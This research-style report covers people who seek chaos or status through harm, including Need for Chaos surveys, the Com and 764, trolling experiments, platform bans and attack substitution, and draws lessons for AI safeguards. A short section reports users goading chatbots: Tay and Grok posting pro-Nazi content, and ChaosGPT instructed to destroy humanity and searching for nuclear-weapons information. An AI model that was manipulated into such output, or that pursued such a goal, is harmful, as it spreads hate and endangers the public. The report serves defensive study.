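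Some people answer surveys carelessly or as a joke. Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set aside their Medium Chaos group for this reason. Its members tended to pick the midpoint on other questions too, and those in the US and UK tended to admit that they do not always take surveys seriously. In one of their surveys, Petersen and colleagues removed everyone who admitted to ever giving joke answers and everyone who gave four very different politicians identical ratings. Need for Chaos still predicted rumour-sharing in that survey, but the effect was the smallest of their surveys, at 4 points. The surveys differed in other ways, so the screening may not be the reason.

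The German test is a reason to treat the estimates for the High Chaos group as upper limits. Bertrams and Krispenz dropped people who failed an attention check or said they had not taken part seriously, although this removed only eight. Of the remaining 817, no one averaged above 5.29 on the seven statements, and three-quarters averaged below 2. The High Chaos group in the four-country study averaged about 6. If 3% to 10% of the German-speaking sample had belonged to such a group, it would have had 25 to 80 members, and many of them should have scored above 5.29. The difference could also be because German speakers are less destructive, or because these volunteers were not a representative sample.

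Joke answers are hard to handle in these surveys because someone who claims to enjoy earthquakes just to shock a researcher is arguably trolling. Removing such respondents reduces the number of insincere answers but may also exclude some of the people the survey is about.

These surveys also do not establish cause and effect. Loneliness might make people want chaos, or a person who talks about burning everything down might lose friends. Petersen and colleagues interviewed some respondents twice and found that when a person's Need for Chaos changed, their attitude to rumours tended to change with it. That rules out a fixed personality trait as the whole explanation, but something else in the person's life could have changed both. Similarly, sadists may be drawn to trolling, or people may come to enjoy cruelty by practising it. Experiments have also shown that circumstances can prompt ordinary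 people to troll.

### From attitude to act

Most of what these surveys measure is much less serious than an attack. Petersen and colleagues asked about intentions to share rumours, though they cite earlier research finding that such intentions matched real sharing fairly well. They also had people play a game for real money, and those with a high Need for Chaos more often chose the aggressive move. In the four-country study, the High Chaos group in the US rated its likelihood of joining an illegal protest 2.8 points higher than the Low Chaos group did, on a 0-to-10 scale. In the UK the difference was only 0.9 points, and the Medium Chaos group, which gave many unserious answers, differed from the Low Chaos group by the same amount.

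The links between Need for Chaos and violence also concern attitudes. Bertrams and Krispenz found that Need for Chaos correlated at 0.48 with the belief that political violence can be justified, and at 0.35 with willingness to support or take part in illegal or violent action for one's own group. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, an analysis of a large representative survey in the United States, found that most people who endorsed political violence were unwilling to engage in it themselves.

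Few researchers have compared people's traits with what they actually did. Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, asked active Reddit users to complete personality questionnaires and share their Reddit activity. Hedrih (2026), in *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced*, describes the results for 114 Americans and their 56,892 comments. People with darker traits said they were uncivil online more often, but their comments were no more toxic than other people's.

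With only 114 people, the study could easily have missed a weak link, though it would probably have detected one as strong as the 0.49 that Hidalgo-Fuentes and colleagues found between sadism and self-reported trolling. Toxicity is also not quite the same as trolling, since a skilled troll can enrage people in polite language. *Do Dark Humour Users Have Dark Tendencies?* comes closer to measuring trolling itself, because it assessed how good people were at it. Of the four dark traits, only sadism clearly predicted this ability, with a correlation of 0.26, about half the average for questionnaires.

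Enjoying destruction also differs from causing it in the case of fire-setting, a more dangerous act. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (Wehner, Ziegler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 222 psychology and medical students in Germany, 16 of whom said they had deliberately set a fire. Students who enjoyed physically hurting people tended to be more interested in fires and were more likely to have set one. Those who enjoyed watching violence, for instance in films or games, were also more interested in fires, but were not significantly more likely to have set one. Sixteen fire-setters are too few for a firm conclusion, but if the distinction holds, enjoying watching violence is a weaker warning sign than enjoying hurting people.

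### What the surveys imply for safeguards

A destructive mood is too common to distinguish attackers from other people. Even the lowest estimate for the High Chaos group, 3% of British respondents, would mean well over a million UK adults if accurate. PERIL has counted 210 nihilistic plots and attacks worldwide since 2014. If a chatbot treated every wish to see society destroyed as a threat, almost all of its alarms would be false.

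Inferring personality from what people type does not look reliable. Hidalgo-Fuentes and colleagues suggest that platforms could detect likely trolls from the language and behaviour typical of people with dark traits. But when Cerulli and colleagues used a computer to estimate those traits from Reddit comments, the estimates did not match the same people's questionnaire answers. People's reports of their own conduct were more informative, as those who said they often posted toxic content did write more toxic comments. Companies that monitor accounts therefore have reason to look at what users do and say they have done, and to put little weight on what kind of person they seem to be.

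Support for political violence also changes with circumstances. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* reports that 32.8% of Americans in 2022 thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political aims. A year later, with no national election under way, the figure was 25.3%. Individuals' Need for Chaos scores are more stable. When Bertrams and Krispenz retested 681 people after about three weeks, the correlation with their first scores was 0.76, and Petersen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.7 over periods of up to ten months. A safeguard that delays someone for an afternoon is therefore unlikely to outlast their wish for destruction, although they may lose patience with a particular plan.

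Some safeguards might strengthen the desire for chaos. Petersen and colleagues warn that silencing or ridiculing people who want chaos could deepen the sense of exclusion behind that desire. Closing someone's account is a mild form of exclusion, but these surveys did not test whether it has that effect. Closing an account is probably worth the risk when a user is planning an attack, but it is much harder to justify when a user has only said that everything should burn.

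## Field studies and arrest records of online groups that harm for status

Few people who say in surveys that society should burn ever harm anyone. To study those who do, researchers have spent years observing the online groups where they gather and have collected members' arrest records. Most of this work is about the Com, and it suggests that many members hurt people largely to impress each other.

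### The Com and its branches

The FBI estimates that the Com has thousands of current or recent members, typically aged 11 to 25, and divides it into three branches. Hacker Com commits cybercrime, such as stealing cryptocurrency or flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Extortion Com blackmails people, many of them children, into sending sexual images or injuring themselves. In Real Life Com commits violence offline. Members often take part in more than one branch and keep contacts in the others in case they need those skills.

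The violent branch began among thieves who hijacked other people's phone numbers, as the FBI (2025) explains in a separate notice. Their online quarrels led to physical attacks, and violence then became a business, with price lists for shootings, kidnappings and stabbings.

Members sell swatting, a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home, as a service. They also use it to distract people during a cryptocurrency theft and to punish fellow members who disobey orders. Some swatting is done for credibility, because the more attention a swatting gets, the more attention the caller gets from the group. The same call could therefore come from someone who wants money, control or status.

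The best-known group in the Com is 764. Its members befriend vulnerable young people online, then manipulate and blackmail them into increasingly harmful acts, according to FBI warnings described in IANS's *US: FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases* (2026). They keep the abusive images and use them to demand more. Victims are typically aged 10 to 17.

Marc-André Argentino, an extremism researcher, spent three and a half years observing the Com from the inside. In *Beyond the Headlines*, he reports that newcomers have to make content for a group before they can join its private chats or appear on its official roster. In practice, this means committing a crime, recording it and sharing the recording. Members then trade the clout they earn for respect, loyalty and access to inner circles. Groups also compete with each other, and Argentino thinks this is why the crimes become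 more extreme, since a member has to outdo what others have already shown.

Argentino also read court records, manifestos and more than 1,100 chat logs, and drew up nine categories of motive and behaviour, including performance, sadism, self-destruction and admiration for earlier attackers. He has not yet worked out which are strong warning signs or how many a person must show, so the list can't yet be used for screening.

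Argentino's list includes narcissism, although surveys find only a weak link between narcissism and trolling. Both findings can be true, because a troll can enjoy a victim's distress in private, while a Com member needs other people to see the result. But his method may also exaggerate the desire for attention, because a researcher watching group chats sees the members who show off and learns much less about those who keep quiet.

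### What the arrest records contain

Argentino collected every publicly available record of arrests linked to the Com from 2020 to 2025. He found 194 arrests in what he counted as 29 countries, though his list names only 28.

| Harm | Number |
|---|---|
| People injured through sadistic sexual exploitation or coerced self-harm | 2,776 |
| People swatted | 1,531 |
| Cybercrime victims | 646 |
| Animals injured | 43 |
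| Properties damaged | 28 |
| Victims killed | 14 |
| Perpetrators killed or injured | 2 |
| **Total** | **5,040** |

Exploitation and coerced self-harm make up 55% of the total, and swatting makes up another 30%. Most of these crimes required little more than a phone, an online account and a willingness to threaten someone. An AI model that refused every question about weapons would have prevented very little of this harm.

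The total comes to about 26 victims per arrest, but one person who makes hoax calls in bulk could account for hundreds, so the average is a poor guide to how many victims a typical member has. Argentino considers the total a gross underestimate. Many victims never report what happened, and some police forces do not recognise these crimes as connected.

The people arrested were 20.4 years old on average, and their victims were 15.3. The youngest person arrested was 11 and the youngest victim was 8, and both groups are getting younger each year. Yet Argentino also writes that most perpetrators are minors, which is hard to reconcile with a median age at arrest of 20. Courts often seal cases that involve children, and in 65 of the 194 cases he had trouble finding information because of the perpetrator's age or restricted court records. If most of the missing ages are those of minors, the true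 average is lower. Some perpetrators may also have been minors when they committed the crimes but adults when police arrested them.

Records from outside the United States are harder to obtain, which skews the data towards American cases. The data probably also overrepresent people who seek clout, because someone who records a crime and shares the video is easier to convict than someone who leaves no evidence. Argentino points out that some of the arrests were only for cybercrime or child sexual exploitation, so not all of the 194 are nihilistic extremists by his definition.

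Distance does little to limit these crimes. PERIL's *Victims Without Borders* (2026) reviews 86 case records linked to 764 and finds that 27 perpetrators had known victims in another country. PERIL expects the true number to be much higher, since public sources contain little about victims. An extortionist who works by text and video can target vulnerable teenagers almost anywhere, so protecting children in one school or country may lead the offender to target others.

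The FBI's caseload has grown quickly, but its published figures are hard to compare. In May 2025 it had more than 250 investigations into 764, according to ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025). By December it had more than 350 into 764 and other nihilistic groups, according to *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025) from NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre. In November 2026 the FBI's deputy director told Congress that it had more than 1,474 pending cases of nihilistic violent extremism (NVE), up about 85% that year. That implies about 800 cases at the start of the year, more than double the December figure, so the FBI may have widened what it counts. Some of the growth could also come from agents applying the NVE label, which was new in 2025.

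### The dispute over "nihilistic violent extremism"

The FBI defines nihilistic violent extremists (NVEs) as people who commit crimes to further political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a desire to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos and destruction. The definition first appeared in court documents in spring 2025.

Argentino's definition of NVE covers people on the fringe who encourage, promote, glorify or commit serious violence for its own sake, with "no clear end state". It therefore excludes people with a goal beyond the violence, which the FBI's definition requires. His definition is also broader in one respect, because it includes people who only glorify violence and may have committed no crime.

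Clifford (2026), a threat analyst at the security company Recorded Future, argues in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* for dropping the FBI's term, mainly because it contradicts itself. Nihilists believe that nothing has meaning or value, so they should have no political goals, yet the FBI's definition requires such goals.

Clifford then argues that the label does not fit the groups it covers. He says members of 764 are not extremists, because they want clout and sexual gratification and there is little evidence that they want to change society. No Lives Matter and Maniacs Murder Cult are extremists, but he sees them as neo-Nazis with a clear aim. They want society to collapse because they expect white supremacists to thrive afterwards. He thinks officials grouped all of them together because they use the same online spaces and do serious harm, and he would classify each group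 separately.

He gives two examples of the confusion. In 2024, No Lives Matter publicly rejected 764 for paying too little attention to neo-Nazi ideology and too much to Satanism and paedophilia. After a shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, several news outlets linked the attackers to nihilistic violent extremism. But the 75-page manifesto attributed to them mentions nihilism only once, as something to fight. Its writers call themselves neo-Nazi accelerationists (people who want to speed up society's collapse).

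In Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, agree that the official definition is flawed but think nihilistic violence is real. They think that requiring a political goal excludes many of the people the definition should cover, while "hatred of society" could describe most jihadists and white supremacists. They count both 764 and the school shooters of the True Crime Community, an online fandom devoted to mass killers, as examples of nihilistic violence. They linked at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024 to such subcultures, and found that these incidents caused twice as many deaths as ideological attacks.

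The analysts sort cases by what attackers wrote and whom they chose to attack. A 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed girls at his school wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", and the analysts classify his attack as nihilistic. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, believed that creating life causes suffering, and he chose a target that fitted this belief. The FBI called his attack nihilistic, but the analysts classify it as ideological.

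Argentino defends the term by pointing to his finding that members often adopt extremist language after they join, and use it to justify what they already wanted to do. In his view, even the groups that borrow Nazi ideas are driven by clout. If so, No Lives Matter's attack on 764 could have been an attempt to gain status over a rival, with ideology as the excuse. A public statement alone cannot settle this, because a sincere neo-Nazi group and a status-seeking one could publish the same text.

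Federal prosecutors still use the label. A court sentenced a 19-year-old leader of a group related to 764 to 40 years in prison. The US Department of Justice's *Nihilistic Violent Extremist Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison in San Antonio* attributed accelerationist goals to such groups, but his crimes were racketeering and the sexual exploitation of children. According to the department's *Leader of Global Violent Extremist Network ‘764’ Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* (2026), a 21-year-old whom it calls a leader of 764 pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiracy to sexually exploit a child.

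These charges fit Clifford's account, but they are weak evidence about motive because prosecutors choose charges they can prove. The United States had not designated 764 a terrorist group when NCITE wrote its report, which also limited the charges available.

Clifford has the stronger case on 764. The FBI itself acknowledges that some members act for sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging, and says it assesses each case individually. But his objection to the word "extremism" does not help classify the Finnish attacker or similar school shooters, for whom the institute's narrower idea of nihilistic violence seems useful. A safeguard designed for "NVE" as a whole would have to work on blackmailers, neo-Nazis and admirers of school shooters, who want different things.

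### Why a desire for clout matters for safeguards

A person who wants clout has a goal, but many different crimes can achieve it. Someone in the Com may value a swatting, a stabbing and the blackmail of a teenager about equally if each would impress the group equally. Blocking one method therefore leads them to switch to another, much as it would with someone who wants only damage.

The audience is harder to replace than the victim. A member needs somewhere to show the recording and viewers whose opinion matters to them, so removing the recording or breaking up the chat takes away the reward for many kinds of crime at once. If only one company acts, the benefit is limited because the group can move to another platform. These measures also do much less against members who want sexual gratification, since a private recording may be enough for them.

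Some members also pay attention to the risk of punishment. The FBI reports that people in the Com deliberately recruit American juveniles to commit crimes, in the mistaken belief that juveniles cannot be prosecuted. The recruiters seem to be passing the risk to younger members, which they would have no reason to do if they were indifferent to prison. This suggests that legal threats can affect at least the recruiters.

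Official attention can become a reward for these groups. Clifford has seen many people tied to 764 and similar groups brag that the authorities now treat them as a terrorist threat on the level of Islamic State or al-Qaida. He argues that making the network a top counterterrorism priority gave its leaders more notoriety and newcomers another reason to join. Canada went further by becoming the first country to list 764 as a terrorist entity, which gave its authorities more legal powers against the group.

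Clifford observed that members enjoy the label, but did not show that it has led to more crime. No one appears to have compared recruitment before and after an official announcement, and the new legal powers may prevent more harm than the publicity causes. Still, authorities can often use their powers without advertising the group. Similarly, an AI company that publishes an account of misuse it has stopped can describe the method for other defenders while leaving out the names and boasts that would raise someone's standing.

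### How different groups use AI

In November 2026 the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against extremist content online, and the institute of the research network VOX-Pol launched *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence*, a report comparing how jihadists, the extreme right, incels and other violent misogynists, and nihilistic networks use AI. According to the summary in VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026), the report's central argument is that "one-size-fits-all" safety tests based on what an AI model can do will miss how particular groups use it.

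Czerwinsky and Macdonald explained in October 2026 that all four kinds of group make images and videos with AI, but for different purposes. Jihadists avoid showing human faces because their form of Islam forbids it, and favour lions, horses and masked fighters. Some use AI interior-design tools to create a luxurious room with a television playing propaganda. Others hide a leader's face in a landscape as an optical illusion, so that viewers have to work out who it is.

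One extreme-right image shows the Christchurch attacker on a child's pink bicycle. Users often add the number of people the killer murdered. Some of these images received thousands of likes, comments or shares on platforms such as TikTok. Crude AI memes are also common in violent nihilistic communities. They may matter more than their quality suggests, because someone who hopes to become famous through violence can see that earlier attackers became famous.

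Lucini (2026) monitored extreme-right, jihadist and True Crime Community circles for *An 'Ode to Violence'* and found that all three regularly used Viggle, an AI video platform with more than 40 million users. The content can look ridiculous to an outsider. In one AI video described by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, a "Carrot Khalifah" tells an army of vegetables that "the Carrot State will rise again", a reference to an Islamic State slogan.

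A general filter would not flag a carrot or a pink bicycle. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want developers to work with outside researchers on separate tests for each kind of group, and to publish what they tested. Their examples show how extremist content gets past general rules, but not what share of it does, so it is unclear how much the separate tests would help.

Tests tailored to each group would also need frequent updates. Argentino describes the online world around the Com as an ever-changing set of subcultures and fandoms, so a list of symbols and jokes would soon go out of date. The argument for tailored tests is more persuasive for propaganda than for dangerous instructions, because the meaning of a meme depends on who shares it, while a working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whatever its reader believes.

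For disruption-seekers, the bigger change may be that hackers are passing AI tools to people who specialise in harassment and violence. Neves and Klein (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, found sellers in nihilistic Telegram channels advertising tools for finding home addresses, swatting people and making child abuse images. One seller promised to "dox in seconds" (uncover someone's private details) and listed tiered prices on its website, as software companies do. Another offered an AI assistant that would search databases for "victims". Some groups gave such tools away for free.

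Neves and Klein also describe a guide that someone shared in a nihilistic channel in March 2026. It combined instructions for bombs and mass shootings with advice on extortion, swatting, stealing passwords and knocking websites offline. A guide like this makes it easier to switch methods, as does a ready-made AI tool that works. The evidence on the tools is mostly advertisements, and at least one tool was still in development, so it is better evidence of what sellers think members want than of what members can do.

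Neves and Klein report that members of hacking groups such as Lapsus$ have also belonged to nihilistic groups. Yet AI companies tend to assign cybercrime and extremism to separate teams, and their public reports on misuse have mostly covered cybercriminals. A user who asks for help with malware one week and praises a school shooter the next could look like a minor concern to each team.

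## Experiments and platform data on trolls and vandals

Researchers can run experiments on trolling, which they cannot do with groups like the Com, and websites keep detailed records of trolls and vandals. Trolling and vandalism are much less harmful than swatting or stabbing, but these studies can show what people did after a website closed their forum or undid their damage, which surveys and arrest records rarely show.

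### How circumstances produce trolls

Personality explains only part of trolling. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a bad mood and a hostile discussion would make ordinary people troll. The researchers recruited 667 Americans through a website for small paid jobs and asked them to take a quiz and then discuss a news article. Half got an easy quiz, and the other half got one too hard to finish in the five minutes allowed. The easy group averaged 11.2 correct answers out of 15 and the hard group 1.9. The researchers then told people how they compared with a supposed average of eight. A questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz left people angrier, more tired and more depressed.

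All participants then read an article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton in the 2016 Democratic primaries, and had to post at least one comment. Half saw three trollish comments already under the article, including one that called Clinton a "soon-to-be felon". The others saw three mild ones. Two experts, who did not know which group a comment came from, judged which of the 791 new comments were trolling.

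| Share of new posts that were trolling | After the easy quiz | After the hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Mild comments already there | 35% | 49% |
| Trollish comments already there | 47% | 68% |

In a statistical model that accounted for people who posted more than once, a hard quiz raised the odds of a troll post by 89%, and trollish comments raised them by 68%. An 89% rise turns odds of one to two into nearly even odds.

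The 35% in the calmest group looks high because the experts counted as trolling any post that was offensive, irrelevant or likely to anger people, whether or not the writer meant it that way. One post they counted said only that Ted Cruz had a very good chance of becoming president. Many of these "trolls" were just rude or off-topic, and perhaps few wanted to cause damage.

Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns in 16.5 million comments on CNN's website from 2012 and 2013, using flags from other readers as a sign of trolling. About a quarter of flagged posts came from people with no earlier flagged posts. When readers had flagged none of the first four posts in a thread, the next post by a newcomer had a 2% chance of being flagged, compared with 49% when they had flagged all four. Part of that gap is probably because some topics make people angrier than others. When the researchers compared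 threads under the same article, they found a smaller difference. Readers flagged 9.6% of later posts in threads that began with a flagged post and 5.9% in other threads.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to predict which posts readers would flag. A model given only information about the previous posts in the discussion ranked a flagged post above an unflagged one 74% of the time, compared with 66% for a model given only the writer's identity. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. They conclude that trolling depends more on the situation than on the person. But they left out users CNN had banned, many of whom were obvious trolls, so their comparison probably understates how much the person matters.

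The most useful finding for safeguards is that people who had just written a flagged post were most likely to write another if they posted again within five minutes, and the risk fell gradually the longer they waited. This supports limiting how often someone can post, a simple form of friction (a delay or extra step that makes harm more tiresome without preventing it). The evidence is not conclusive, because people with more self-control may wait longer anyway. Friction should work much better on someone who is lashing out after a bad day than on someone who comes back every evening to upset people.

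### Closing a whole forum

In 2015, Reddit, a website made up of thousands of user-run forums, closed several forums for harassment. These included r/fatpeoplehate, which had more than 150,000 subscribers, and a violently racist forum with more than 20,000. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared about 25,500 people who had posted in these two forums with the same number of similar users from similar forums that Reddit had left open.

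After Reddit banned the two forums, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on the site, versus 10% of a comparison group of similar users. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. Those who stayed posted about as much as the comparison group, but their use of hate words fell by 91% and 81%, respectively, relative to that group. The forums they moved to did not become significantly more hateful. Users quickly set up copies of the banned forums, but within weeks Reddit had closed the copies or they had died out.

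The size of the drop in hate speech depends on how it is measured. The 91% and 81% come from two short lists of words that the researchers checked by hand. On longer, computer-generated lists, the drops were 82% and 59%. Counting words also misses people who express the same hatred in new language. In *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues describe the evidence on community bans in general as incomplete and mixed.

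Some of the people who left Reddit carried on elsewhere. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a rival site where new versions of both forums had appeared. They concluded that the ban worked for Reddit but probably did not make the internet as a whole less hateful. In the BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech*, Whitney Phillips, an expert on social media, warned that studies of a single platform can create "a sense of false security".

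*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two Reddit communities to their new websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The leaders of both communities told members to move to the new sites. The researchers fitted trend lines to activity in the 120 days before and after Reddit acted. The table shows the level of each line on the day Reddit acted.

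| Daily activity | The_Donald, on Reddit | The_Donald, new site | Incels, on Reddit | Incels, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 26,650 | 12,234 | 4,840 | 2,189 |
| Active users | 7,593 | 2,819 | 960 | 183 |
| Newcomers | 215 | 137 | 225 | 10 |

Both communities lost more than half of their posts and over 60% of their active users. The remaining members posted more often on average, but mainly because the most committed members were the most likely to move. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tracked 8,651 members of The_Donald who kept the same username, and most posted less than before. The most active quarter cut their posting by about three-quarters. Part of that drop is a statistical effect, since people selected for an unusually busy period tend to look less active later. Even so, there was no sign that the ban had made the most committed members more active.

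The_Donald did become more hostile. Among the members whom the researchers could follow, the share of posts that an automated tool rated as toxic rose by about 32%. The 10% rise for Incels could have been chance. If the 32% applied to everyone on The_Donald's new site, the total number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about 40%, because there were far fewer posts. The share may also have risen because members no longer had to follow Reddit's rules, rather than because they had become angrier.

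Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed only one new site for each community, so they counted members who went elsewhere as having left. The measured losses are therefore an upper limit on attrition, since some of those members had only moved to other sites. The amount of posting may also be a poor measure of danger, because a forum can lose thousands of casual members and keep the one who would attack someone. The researchers acknowledge that the link between toxic posts and offline harm is unclear. They advise banning such communities early, while there are fewer members who could move to a new site.

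### Networks that prepare for bans

The Com is harder to disperse than these forums were. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Beyond Extremism* (2026), written for GNET, describes members of 764 who keep dozens or hundreds of spare email addresses, phone numbers and profiles. Groups set up backup chats so they can regroup after a takedown. Members of the True Crime Community use shared tags to find each other again when a platform removes their accounts.

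The institute compared the rules of ten platforms in November 2025 and found that they prohibited most of the harms these groups cause, although only Instagram's rules clearly covered swatting. It considers enforcement the main problem. Platforms remove accounts one at a time and, like AI companies, divide the work among separate teams.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue wants platforms to make it harder for banned users to return by blocking their devices as well as their accounts, and by treating the regrouping tags as a sign of a returning user. It also wants companies to map a network and remove it from many platforms at once, as police and companies have done with Islamic State and with Terrorgram, a neo-fascist network on Telegram. These proposals address the weakness that the Reddit studies exposed, since a member who loses every platform on the same day has nowhere obvious to meet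 the others. But the institute gives no before-and-after figures, so it's unclear how many members would give up.

Reddit's results probably overstate what a ban would do to the Com. Someone who enjoyed mocking strangers on a popular website could easily lose interest when that became inconvenient. A 764 member may have committed a crime to join, and would lose more standing by leaving. In December 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue linked the True Crime Community to a surge of school attacks across 15 countries that autumn. Removing accounts has not ended the threat, although there might have been more attacks without the removals.

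The institute also warns against answering these groups with public messages about why violence is wrong. Members may mock the messages and turn them into propaganda, which gives the group more attention.

### Quick repair on Wikipedia

Wikipedia vandals resemble disruption-seekers on a small scale. Someone who wants to replace an article with an insult can pick almost any of Wikipedia's millions of articles, so guarding a few achieves little. Wikipedia instead lets almost anyone edit most pages and makes damage easy to undo. In theory this also discourages vandals, because almost nobody reads an insult that disappears within seconds.

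Much of the repair of vandalism on Wikipedia is automatic. ClueBot NG, a program that finds and reverses vandalism, catches about 40% of it when set to misjudge no more than one good edit in a thousand, according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. An earlier setting caught about 55% but allowed two and a half times as many mistakes.

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these breakdowns as a natural experiment. Without the program, damaging edits took almost twice as long to reverse, though people eventually found and undid the ones it would have caught.

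This shows that the program made repair faster, but not that faster repair discouraged vandals, because Geiger and Halfaker measured how the defenders responded and did not report whether vandalism increased. If quick repair removes the reward, vandals should have made more bad edits during the breakdowns, or come back more often when their edits stayed up longer. Even a careful count might have shown no effect, since few vandals would have known that the program was down, and a few days may be too short for a habit to change.

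There is some evidence that people lose interest when others undo their work. A study described in *Recent research* (2011), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, found that editors became slightly less active (by 0.1 standard deviations) in the week after someone reversed one of their edits, while similar editors became more active. The figure covers editors in general, most of whom were presumably trying to help.

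Reversing edits may discourage vandals, but it also discourages well-meaning people. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, found that Wikipedia's automated tools for rejecting edits were partly responsible for driving away newcomers. Honest beginners may feel unwelcome when their edits are reversed, while a determined vandal may see a reversal as a challenge.

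Quick repair should work best on someone who wants the public to see the damage. But a vandal who takes a screenshot before someone restores the page can still show it to friends.

### Pranks on AI systems

People have trolled AI systems for years, usually in front of an audience. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that wrote like a teenager. Users found that it would repeat what they told it to, and soon had it posting racist and pro-Nazi remarks. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

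In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an AI agent that ran on OpenAI's models and used a program called Auto-GPT to work toward a goal over many steps. The user told it to destroy humanity and posted the results online. The agent searched the web for information about nuclear weapons and wrote some menacing tweets, but did no known damage. The user may have meant it as a joke, but the agent was harmless only because it was incompetent.

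In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly to users on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after users goaded it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed Grok, said Grok had been too eager to please. xAI was also partly to blame, because it had recently changed Grok's instructions. In early 2026 posts calling for the end of humanity appeared on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. Security researchers found that people could pose as agents there, so some of the most alarming posts may have been human pranks.

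### What carries over to AI services

The companies that ran Tay and Grok could remove the reward much as Wikipedia does, by deleting the posts and fixing or withdrawing the chatbot. Most chatbot conversations are private, which changes how well each of these measures works.

Of these measures, friction transfers best to AI services. A service could make users wait after several refused requests in a row, which would probably put off some people who are angry or bored, though none of these studies tested this on a chatbot. An attacker who has been planning for weeks can wait out an hour's delay. Users can also open another chatbot in seconds, so a delay on one service does little unless its rivals have one too.

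Fast repair works on Wikipedia because the damage stays on Wikipedia's own pages, but it is only partly effective for AI models. A company can correct a weakness in its model soon after someone finds it, which protects against the next person who tries to exploit it, but the company cannot take back instructions that a user has already copied or an image that someone has already saved.

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack uses it as a means to an end, and other people see the result later and elsewhere. An AI company therefore usually has no audience to remove, so denying clout falls mostly to the social media platforms where people post AI-made videos or boast about what they have done.

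Privacy also removes some of the influences that Cheng and colleagues studied. A chatbot user sees no trolls to imitate, but no other readers can object or flag the conversation, so the company has to notice problems itself.

The Reddit bans are a poor guide to what happens when an AI company closes one person's account. The_Donald's new site had fewer people than the old forum, which made it worse for anyone who wanted company or attention. A rival chatbot is just as useful to someone who doesn't care who else uses it. People who lose a chatbot account are therefore probably less likely to quit than members of a closed forum were, and more likely to move to another service.

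## What happened when one method of attack was closed off

Airports and police forces have sometimes made one method of attack much harder within a few weeks, and researchers have counted what attackers did afterwards. The best evidence comes from two very different groups, the terrorists who faced airport metal detectors in the 1970s and the customers of booters, which are cheap illegal services that knock websites or home connections offline. Many of the terrorists belonged to organisations committed to violence, while booter customers are mostly young people who want to beat or annoy someone in an online game.

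### Metal detectors and hijackings

Hijackers seized or tried to seize 39 flights from American airports in 1969. The airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, and there were only two attempts that year.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at what terrorists did instead. They counted each type of transnational attack (one involving more than one country) in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. Their method combines vector autoregression, which predicts several series of numbers from one another's past values, with a test for the effect of each policy. In simplified form, the equation is

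$$y_t = a + A_1y_{t-1} + \dots + A_ky_{t-k} + Cz_t + e_t$$

where $y_t$ lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter $t$, and the $A$ terms describe how earlier attacks of every type affect it. Each entry in $z_t$ stands for a policy and switches on when that policy starts. $C$ is the effect of each policy on each type of attack, and $e_t$ is chance. Because the equation covers all the types together, it can pick up a rise in kidnappings that follows a fall in hijackings.

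Enders and Sandler found that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers hold hostages inside a building) increased. After the United States fortified its embassies, barricade missions fell in the long run and assassinations rose. Economic theory predicts this kind of substitution.

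In a University of Alabama article, *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders concluded from this research that "defensive policies do little to thwart terrorism", because terrorists look for the weakest link. That claim goes further than his own results, since Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had rated metal detectors the most successful of the four policies they studied. In a more cautious summary of the evidence, Public Safety Canada, a government department, concludes that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may shift terrorists toward other attacks, and that fortifying embassies does not appear to reduce attacks on them.

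The total numbers do not show whether the switch cancelled out the benefit. In the US State Department figures that Sandler reproduces, transnational attacks averaged 290 a year from 1968 to 1972, with 81 deaths a year, and 399 a year from 1973 to 1977, with 267 deaths a year. Terrorism clearly did not decline overall, but it was already growing before 1973, and nobody knows how much worse the later years would have been with unguarded airports.

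Sandler's figures also suggest that attackers changed location. From 1998 to 2000 there was only one transnational attack on American soil, but 480 on American interests around the world. Strong defences at home may have pushed attackers abroad, although Americans abroad may always have been easier for foreign groups to reach.

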